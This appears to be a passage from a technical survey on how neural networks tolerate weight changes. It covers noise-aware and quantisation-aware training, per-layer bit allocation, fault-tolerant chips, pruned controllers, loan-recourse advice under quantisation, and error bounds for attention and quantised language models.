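Training for tolerance to weight changes clearly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Tsai and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. All rows below except the first use μ = 0.0001.

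| λ | No weight change | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 11.6% |
| 0.00045 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 11.5% |
| 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 17.6% |

Training that raises accuracy at ε = 0.001 from 13.1% to 36.8% also lowers clean accuracy by 11.4 points. Increasing λ beyond 0.0005 lowers both. The added computation is a smaller concern, since the extra terms lengthened a training epoch on MNIST from 5.1 to 6.7 seconds.

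It is unclear from these results whether the method would work on large models. The penalty contains a product of row sums, so it can grow exponentially with depth. A bound built from similar products was about 10^32 for the pretrained ResNet18 discussed earlier. To keep such a penalty comparable to an ordinary classification loss, λ would have to start near 10^−32 and change constantly as the row sums fell. Tsai and colleagues note that errors grow so quickly through the layers that training can allow for only small weight changes.

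Penalising logarithms would help, because the logarithm of a product grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Tsai and colleagues tried this for the μ term on the small MNIST network, with similar or slightly better results. They did not try it for the λ term, which causes most of the difficulty. Their theorems also do not cover normalisation layers or attention. The standard CIFAR-10 network reaches only 58.7% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the Wide ResNet above, so it is unclear how much accuracy a strong classifier would lose.

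### Adding noise or rounding during training

Noise-aware training draws a random change N to the weights at every step and minimises the average of loss(W + N). It uses no bound, but a small case shows that it reduces the same quantities. Suppose a network has two linear layers, an input x, a first weight matrix U with k rows and an output weight vector v. Its output is v · (Ux), and training minimises the squared error. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on every weight adds exactly

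σ²(‖v‖²‖x‖² + ‖Ux‖²) + σ⁴k‖x‖²

to the expected squared error. The product ‖v‖²‖x‖² is the squared length of the input times the squared amplification by the second layer, and ‖Ux‖² is the squared length of the vector that reaches the second layer. Both correspond to factors in the layer-by-layer bound. The difference is that training penalises their typical effect on real inputs, so it avoids the looseness of worst-case norms. For the same reason it guarantees nothing about an unlucky or deliberately chosen weight change.

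Training with noise also makes this model less accurate when the noise is absent. With one hidden neuron, an input of 1 and a target y greater than σ², the best weights under noise produce a noise-free output of y − σ². For a target of 1 and σ = 0.3, the trained network outputs 0.91. The output is below the target because training favors smaller weights, which pass on less noise.

If a network's weights will later be rounded, the noise added during training should scale with the weights. With a fixed σ, a classifier can reduce the effect of the noise by enlarging its weights. In the three-layer example, doubling the norms from 1 to 2 with e held at 0.1 raises the margin ratio from 1.07 to 2.24. But when the rounding grid is fitted to the largest weight, doubling the weights also doubles the rounding error, which cancels the gain.

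Gaussian noise is a reasonable stand-in for rounding only at moderate precision. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) models each channel's rounding errors as Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, and checks the fit on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The errors had a single peak near zero, especially at 4 bits, but were more spread out and less Gaussian at 2 bits. Even when the fit is good, the estimated layer error can be wrong, because errors that look Gaussian individually can still be correlated.

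Quantisation-aware training instead applies the actual rounding. The network computes its output and loss with rounded values, and training updates a full-precision copy of the weights. This is difficult because the gradient is zero almost everywhere when activations are rounded, as *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

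The usual solution, as with attacks on rounded networks, is to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. In training, this is called the straight-through estimator. It works well in practice, though the same paper notes that most theory about it assumes Gaussian inputs or data generated by a network of the same kind. The paper makes neither assumption, but its results concern performance on new data and cover only two-layer networks.

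Small updates can also make a weight near a rounding threshold flip repeatedly between two rounded values, as *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves between 0.049 and 0.051 jumps between 0 and 0.1 in the rounded network. The remedies the survey lists include replacing hard rounding with a smooth curve for most of training. Other methods in the survey learn the range of the grid along with the weights, balancing the smaller step of a narrower range against larger errors for the weights outside it.

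Quantisation-aware training prepares a network for one particular rounding scheme, whereas the interval training described earlier covers every rounding error up to a limit. Quantisation-aware training may also conflict with other aims. In 2020, Song and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and got a worse result than with adversarial training alone, although they did not publish the figures.

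### Choosing quantisation levels by layer error

An engineer can also leave the weights alone and choose the precision of each layer separately. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, start every layer at 1 bit and add bits until it meets two conditions:

- the spectral norm of the rounded matrix is at most 110% of the original norm
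- the layer error is at most 0.3 if the original norm is below 3, and at most 1.5 otherwise.

They do this with evenly spaced levels and with logarithmic levels, which are closer together near zero, and keep the spacing that gives the smaller layer error. The procedure needs no input data.

The table shows results for networks that were first adversarially trained. The mean layer error covers only the layers where the two quantised versions differ.

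| Dataset | Weights | Mean layer error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | full precision | – | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 3-bit logarithmic | 1.83 | 93.5% |
| MNIST | chosen layer by layer | 0.91 | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | full precision | – | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3-bit logarithmic | 0.26 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | chosen layer by layer | 0.26 | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the bit width layer by layer recovers most of the lost accuracy without raising the average number of bits per layer. Three of the 32 layers get 4 bits, nine get 2 bits and the rest get 3 bits. Under a direct PGD attack, the resulting network scored 48.6%, slightly higher than the full-precision network's 46.8%.

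The thresholds are hard to justify. A layer with a norm of 2.9 may have an error of about 10% of its norm, while a layer with a norm of 3 may have an error of 50%. Song and colleagues say they chose these values by experiment and do not try to justify them.

The MNIST results also contradict the fixed threshold of 1 for the layer error in their 2020 paper. The two quantised networks differ in only two layers. For the 3-bit logarithmic version, the reported mean of 1.83 and standard deviation of 1.65 imply an error of at least 3.0 in one of them. That network still scored 93.5%, 4.9 points below full precision. On CIFAR-10, two networks with the same mean error differ by 48 points. The less accurate one may have a few badly rounded layers that the mean doesn't reveal, since its errors were three times as spread out.

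The threshold of 1 also seems to come from confusing the norm of the error matrix E_l with the norm of the layer's weight matrix. A layer whose weight matrix has a norm above 1 can amplify an error that arrives from earlier layers. But E_l multiplies the whole activation, not just the incoming error, so a norm of 1 has no special meaning for it.

No fixed threshold on layer error can work, because rescaling can move a layer across the threshold without changing the rounded network's outputs. Suppose we multiply all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without biases by 10 and divide those in the next layer by 10. If each layer's grid is fitted to its largest weight, the rounded network computes exactly the same outputs as it did before rescaling, but the first of the two layers has ten times the layer error.

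The relative error e_l / s_l does not change under this rescaling, so it can be used to decide which layers get more bits. To first order, each layer adds ‖x‖ times the product bound times e_l / s_l to the bound on the output change. An extra bit roughly halves e_l, so it reduces the bound most in the layer with the largest relative error. With relative errors of 20%, 5% and 5%, an extra bit in the first layer reduces their sum from 30% to 20%, while an extra bit in either of the others reduces it only to 27.5%. If the layers differ in size, they should be compared by this reduction divided by the number of weights that need the extra bit. Because the product bound is loose, the comparison is useful for ranking layers but does not guarantee that the resulting network is accurate enough.

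Layer errors also don't account for the margin, and the 2020 experiments suggest that the margin matters. Song and colleagues rounded three CIFAR-10 networks to 3 bits. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 47.9%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. The third network, which had extra training on examples designed to move the decision boundaries further from the data, fell only from 93.8% to 90.1%. Yet it had the largest layer errors of the three in four of the last five layers, where Song and colleagues measured them. Its wider margins are a plausible explanation for its tolerance, although larger errors in the unmeasured layers could also account for the other networks' losses.

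## Uses in faulty hardware, control and language models

Researchers have used bounds on networks with perturbed weights to help make at least four kinds of decision, and some of these uses have been tested more than others.

| Use | Decision | What the bound limits | Tests of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with random faults | how many neurons and copies to build | the probability of a large output change | simulated faults |
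| Pruned controllers | how many weights to remove | the error in one control action | none |
| Advice on automated decisions | how many bits to keep | the change in each class score | public datasets, with measured score changes in place of the bound |
| Language models | how many bits to keep | the output change of a simplified model | a small simulation and standard benchmarks |

### Random faults

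In a neuromorphic chip, each neuron is a separate physical circuit. Some of these circuits fail, so the designer has to decide how much spare capacity to include. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) studied failures that leave a neuron's output stuck at zero. Each neuron fails independently with a small probability p, and the aim is to keep the error within a set tolerance with at least a chosen probability.

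Bounds based on spectral norms are too pessimistic for this problem. Suppose that a network outputs the average of 10,000 neurons, all with activation 1, and that ten of them fail. The output falls by 0.001. The weight error has spectral norm √10 / 10,000 and the activation vector has length 100, so the norm-based bound is 0.032. This is about 32 times too large because the bound covers the case where the ten failed neurons carried the whole length of the activation vector. In a deeper network, each later layer multiplies the bound by its own spectral norm. Before the chip is built, nobody knows which neurons will fail, so a bound that must always hold has to cover the failure of all 10,000.

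Averaging over random failures gives a much smaller figure. If p is 0.001, the output of this network falls by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. If the output depended on a single neuron, the average fall would be the same, but the standard deviation would be 0.03.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues extend this calculation to deep networks. For each neuron i in a layer, let c_i be its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This estimates how far the output falls if the neuron fails. To first order,

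mean output change = −p × (sum of c_i)

variance of the output change = p × (sum of c_i²).

One forward and one backward pass give every c_i. In a wide network whose neurons contribute about equally, each c_i is roughly proportional to 1/n for a layer of n neurons, so the variance falls as 1/n while the mean stays the same. Chebyshev's inequality uses the mean and variance to bound the probability of a large change in the output. In the averaging network, the chance that the output falls by more than 0.003 is at most 2.5%.

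The formulas rest on strong assumptions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that p is at most about 0.0001 to 0.001, that each layer has at least about 100 neurons, and that the network approaches a smooth limit as it widens, in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. They state that their guarantees hold for layer widths between 1/p and 1/p², or between a thousand and a million neurons when p = 0.001. The activation function must be smooth, because the derivative of a ReLU network can change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off.

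Their experiments go beyond these conditions. In one, they trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons on MNIST with different rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then made first-layer neurons fail with probability 5%. Networks trained with more dropout tolerated faults better. When used to rank pairs of networks by dropout rate, the variance formula got 3.6% of pairs wrong, compared with 31.7% for a variance calculated from spectral norms. The formula for the mean got 40.8% wrong, not much better than guessing.

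They also report that the formulas predict the size of the error in VGG16, and that among VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNet, the networks with wider layers tolerate faults better. This comparison used a single image and a failure probability of 1%, and all the faults were simulated. These image classifiers use ReLU-type activations, so the results support the formulas as estimates but do not test the guarantee.

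Adding neurons reduces the variance but not the mean error. To make large errors rarer, El-Mhamdi and colleagues run several copies of the network and take the median of each output. Their method requires each copy's error to exceed the tolerance less than a third of the time. On MNIST they used 20 copies to reach a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Twenty copies are enough if each fails 10% of the time, since at least half fail at once about seven times in a million. If each fails a third of the time, at least half fail at once in 9% of cases. Both figures assume independent faults, so they do not hold if, for example, one power supply failure affects every copy.

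A stuck neuron removes only its own contribution. The formulas therefore don't cover bit flips, which can make a weight enormous.

### Noise in analogue memory

Analogue in-memory chips multiply vectors by weights inside the memory that stores the weights, so every weight is slightly inaccurate. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a published model of this error, which adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to each weight, with a size that depends on that weight and on the largest weight. Converting signals between digital and analogue form also adds rounding errors.

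An engineer could calculate a layer error from this model by putting the layer's largest standard deviation into the random-matrix formula given earlier for analogue noise. Recent hardware work seems to rely on noise models, simulation and retraining instead. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes training with noise as a fundamental tool for these chips. It cites defensive quantisation, a training penalty published by Lin and colleagues in 2019, as a way to control the Lipschitz constant explicitly. Lin and colleagues tested the penalty with rounded activations and attacks on the input.

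*A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) adds the error distribution of an analogue circuit at 70°C to a simulated LSTM, a network that processes sequences. Accuracy falls from 91.2% to 90.1%. The errors average 0.45 of the circuit's smallest output step. An offset shared by all the outputs does not average out in a wider network, so this matters for any bound that relies on errors cancelling.

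When a model runs repeatedly on its own output, the timing of an error also matters. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and refining it over many steps with the same network. *ASSERT* (2026) applied a noise model for analogue hardware at different stages of this process. Applying it in the earliest stage damaged the images most, because every later step built on the result. A bound on a single pass through the network cannot capture this difference.

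### Pruned controllers

A controller's errors affect its later inputs, because each action changes the state it sees next. Drones and small robots often run neural controllers on chips with little memory, so engineers have to decide how many weights they can remove without making the machine unsafe.

Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, bounds how much pruning can change a single action. If pruning changes only one layer, the bound is the earlier output bound with the state s as the input. Second-order pruning chooses weights by estimating how much their removal would change a layer's output, but the bound uses only the spectral norm of the removed weights. It therefore holds for any pruning method, but does not account for how well the method finds harmless weights to remove. The bound requires 1-Lipschitz activations,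 and Shamrai includes GELU among these, although its Lipschitz constant is about 1.13.

For pruning in several layers, Shamrai adds up the single-layer bounds, using the original spectral norms throughout. This leaves out products of errors, and the result can be too small. Take two ReLU layers without biases, each with the weight matrix

[[3, 3, −1], [−1, 3, 3], [3, −1, 3]].

The matrix has a spectral norm of 5. Removing its smallest weights, the −1 entries, gives a layer error of 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), every output rises from 25 to 36, so the output changes by 11 times the length of the input. This exceeds the limit given by Shamrai's sum, which is 1 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 10 times. The layer-by-layer bound is exact here, at 6² − 5² = 11.

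Even a correct bound on one action does not limit the error that builds up over time. Let d_t be the distance between the states that the original and pruned controllers reach after t steps from the same start. Suppose that pruning changes any action by at most η, and that changing an action by 1 moves the next state by at most b. Let c be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the map from one state to the next when the original controller is in charge. Then

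d_(t+1) ≤ c × d_t + b × η.

If c is less than 1, the system shrinks old errors as new ones arrive, and d_t never exceeds bη / (1 − c). If c is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with time.

The method used to calculate c can determine whether the bound is useful. Consider a system with one state variable, x_(t+1) = 1.1x_t + 0.1u_t, and the controller u_t = −3x_t. Substituting the controller gives x_(t+1) = 0.8x_t, so c is 0.8. If pruning changes each action by at most 0.01, the state never strays more than 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 from its original path. Calculating separate Lipschitz constants for the system and the controller, then combining them, gives c = 1.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4, and the bound after 100 steps is about 10^12. Lipschitz constants ignore signs, so this method adds the controller's stabilizing effect instead of subtracting it.

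The pruned controller must also keep the state within a limited region, because Shamrai's bound grows with ‖s‖ and a fixed η applies only there. In the example, it does so if the original controller's path always stays at least 0.005 from the region's edge.

The last step is to bound the change in the return, the discounted sum of future rewards that the controller was trained to maximise. In the example, the states differ by at most 0.005 and the actions by at most 3 × 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.025. If the reward changes by no more than the sum of these differences, and each step's reward is weighted 99% as much as the previous one, the return changes by at most 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. Shamrai defines the return but assumes only that rewards are bounded. A bounded reward can still drop sharply, for instance when a drone touches a wall, so a small error in the drone's path can greatly reduce the return.

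Shamrai reports no experiments. He acknowledges that the bounds cover only the immediate action and suggests extending them to the return with contraction arguments, which require c to be below 1.

In *HyperSNN*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested quantised controllers in four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The controllers achieved rewards comparable to those of conventional networks while using an estimated 1.4% to 10% of the energy. The reward for a whole episode reflects accumulated error, which is an advantage over a bound on a single action, but the tests covered only the simulated starting states and disturbances.

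Yan and colleagues' theory adds little to this evidence. They assume that the output moves at most L times as far as the weights, but they don't derive L. They conclude that changing each of D weights by at most δ moves the output by at most D × L × δ. Because they measure the distance between weights with the Euclidean norm, the bound could be tightened to √D × L × δ.

### Advice about automated decisions

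When a lender's model rejects a loan application, the lender may tell the applicant which changes would lead to approval. This advice is called algorithmic recourse. If the lender computes it with the full-precision network but then deploys a quantised one, an applicant might follow the advice and still be refused. The lender therefore has to decide how far it can quantise the network without making the advice wrong.

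Good advice on how to change an input to get a different decision from a network is unusually fragile under weight changes. It recommends the smallest change that works, which usually puts the input just past the decision boundary, where the margin is small. A weight change can therefore invalidate much of this advice even if the network stays accurate on ordinary inputs.

*When Bits Break Recourse* gives a condition under which advice still works after quantisation. If quantisation changes each class score by at most ε at the advised point, and the original margin there exceeds 2ε, the network still gives the desired decision. For a feed-forward network with 1-Lipschitz activations, the paper bounds ε layer by layer, taking activation lengths from a small region around the advised point instead of from a product of norms.

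The experiments measured ε by running both networks, so they don't show how loose the layer bound is. They used the public datasets Adult (incomes from census data), German Credit, and COMPAS (reoffending). The advice could not include changes to fixed attributes such as age. The last three columns show how much of the advice failed after quantisation.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, quantised | Uniform 4-bit | Mixed precision | Trained to preserve advice |
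|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.8% | 85.6–85.7% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| German Credit | 77.2% | 77.0–77.1% | 14.1% | 11.0% | 5.2% |
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.5–68.7% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 7.4% |

Uniform 4-bit quantisation lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it makes about one in six pieces of advice fail and raises the average cost of the lowest-cost successful change by 19% to 23%. The method in the last column adds a term to the training loss that is lower when the quantised network gives the desired decision at advised points. This halves the failures and limits the cost increase to between 6% and 8%. Without the added term, failures on Adult return to 12.0%.

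Rounding may not be the only cause of the effect. Retraining a model can invalidate advice even at full precision, and the networks in the table went through quantisation-aware training, which can move weights much further than rounding does. An estimate of e_l based on half a quantisation step may therefore be too small for these networks.

With mixed precision, 71% of the advised points on Adult had margins above 2ε, and none of that advice failed. Zero failures follow from this condition once ε has been measured at the same points, so the result is not independent support for the theory. Among the points that missed the condition, 42% of the advice failed. Training to preserve advice raised the share of points that met the condition to 86%. The reported failure rate of 36% among the remaining 14% implies 5.0% overall, but the table gives 6.1%.

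In tests on images, the advice consisted of edits to an image's content. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, mixed-precision quantisation invalidated 6.1% of the advice at an average of 8 bits, 14.6% at 4 bits and 20.1% at 3 bits.

A lender that already has the quantised network can check a particular piece of advice without a bound by running the network on the advised point, or it can use that network to compute the advice. A bound is more useful before the quantised network exists, or when people will follow the advice only approximately. To protect someone who ends up within a distance r of the advised point, the margin there must exceed 2ε + √2 × Lip(f) × r, where ε covers the whole neighbourhood. The applicant has to do more to follow advice with this larger margin.

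### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A language model represents each piece of text, or token, as a vector. Attention updates a token by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can see. The weights in this average come from a softmax over scores. Each score is the dot product of a query, computed from the token being updated, and a key, computed from a token it can see.

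A case with one-dimensional tokens shows how this can become arbitrarily sensitive. Suppose that a token x attends to two other tokens, a and −a, and that all the weight matrices equal 1. The scores are ax and −ax, and the weighted average is

a × tanh(ax).

The output's slope at x = 0 is a², where a sets the size of the tokens. If a is 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 7.6. If a is 100, moving x by only 0.01 moves the output by 76. Larger tokens make the scores respond faster to x and put the two possible answers further apart, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every a.

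If all tokens lie between −R and R, the slope with respect to x is at most R². A bounded region therefore restores a finite constant. It also allows a bound on the effect of a weight change. Suppose that every token vector has length at most R. Let the query, key and value matrices have spectral norms s_Q, s_K and s_V and errors e_Q, e_K and e_V, and divide the scores by √d as usual, where d is the dimension of the queries. No score then changes by more than

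η = (R² / √d) × [(s_Q + e_Q)(s_K + e_K) − s_Q s_K],

and the output changes by at most R × [e_V + 2 s_V tanh(η/2)]. The tanh appears because attention weights always add up to 1, so even a huge score error can only move weight from some tokens to others.

Layer normalisation, which most language models apply before attention, can keep the inputs to attention within a bounded region. In its basic form, it rescales a vector with N entries to a length of about √N. With N = d = 64, spectral norms of 1 and errors of 0.01, the bound on the output change is 1.4, while the largest possible output is 8. With N = 4,096 and d = 128, which are more typical of a large model, the same errors give η = 7.3. The bound is then 128, twice the largest possible output, which makes it uninformative.

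Normalisation divides a vector by its size, so it magnifies differences between very small vectors. Software adds a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero, but with a constant of 10^−5 the slope can still reach about 316.

Another approach is to limit the model's sensitivity during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the norms of the weight matrices small throughout training. A small model with a Lipschitz bound of 2 reached about 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Larger models, with about 140 million parameters, reached only about 21% on internet text when the bound was small. When a model matched an ordinary model's 39%, its bound exceeded 10^260. The method can therefore guarantee a limit on a transformer's sensitivity, but at useful accuracy the limit was too large to be meaningful.

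### Rounding the weights of a language model

Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, proves a bound on the output change for a simplified transformer. The model consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network with L layers, and every input entry lies between −D and D. The theorem says that the output moves by at most ε if no weight moves by more than a limit proportional to

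ε / (H × N_h × n^(L+3)),

where H is the width between the two parts, N_h is the number of attention heads and n is the number of bits per weight.

Zhang's simplifications remove much of what makes attention difficult to analyse. The model uses a ReLU instead of the softmax, omits layer normalisation and takes a single input vector instead of a sequence, so attention is never divided among tokens. Its sensitivity still grows with its input. In one dimension with all weights equal to 1, the attention part computes ReLU(x × x) × x = x³, whose slope is 3x². The input must therefore be bounded, and the allowed weight change for the attention part shrinks as D³.

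The short formula also does not show the effect of depth. In Zhang's separate theorem for the feed-forward part, the allowed weight change is divided by the width raised to the power L. With a width of 4,096, each extra layer makes the allowed change 4,096 times smaller, which requires about 12 more bits per weight. The same exponential dependence on depth makes other worst-case parameter bounds vacuous for deep networks.

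It is puzzling that the formula allows a smaller weight change when the number of bits, n, is larger. Rounding error roughly halves with each added bit, so the bound on the output change is proportional to n^(L+3) / 2^n. For L = 2, this bound rises until about 7 bits and then falls. At the low precisions that matter most, the theorem therefore does not support Zhang's conclusion that the gap shrinks steadily as bits are added.

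Zhang tested the theory on a small simulated regression problem and found that the output change per unit of weight change fell as n increased. He takes this as confirmation. But the theorem's upper limit on that ratio rises with n, so the theorem allows this result but does not predict it.

In practice, developers judge quantised language models by their performance. Zhang also uses performance measures: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks. The table shows average benchmark accuracy for some of the models, all of which he trained with rounded weights.

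| Model | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-125M | 40.1% | 43.5% | 47.5% |
| LLaMA-1B | 47.9% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA-8B | 51.7% | 61.6% | 68.3% |

Engineers can use these tests, but not the theorem, to choose a bit width. For LLaMA-8B, going from 4 bits to 3 lowers the test score by 6.7 percentage points, which they can weigh against the memory saved.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, MobileLLM-125M scored 52.2% at 4 bits and 61.8% at 2 bits, although its average over all eight benchmarks fell. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the 2-bit model may have answered "yes" almost every time. A score can stay the same even when individual answers change, as happened with the advice on loans. Comparing the original and quantised models answer by answer would reveal both problems, though only for the prompts in the test.
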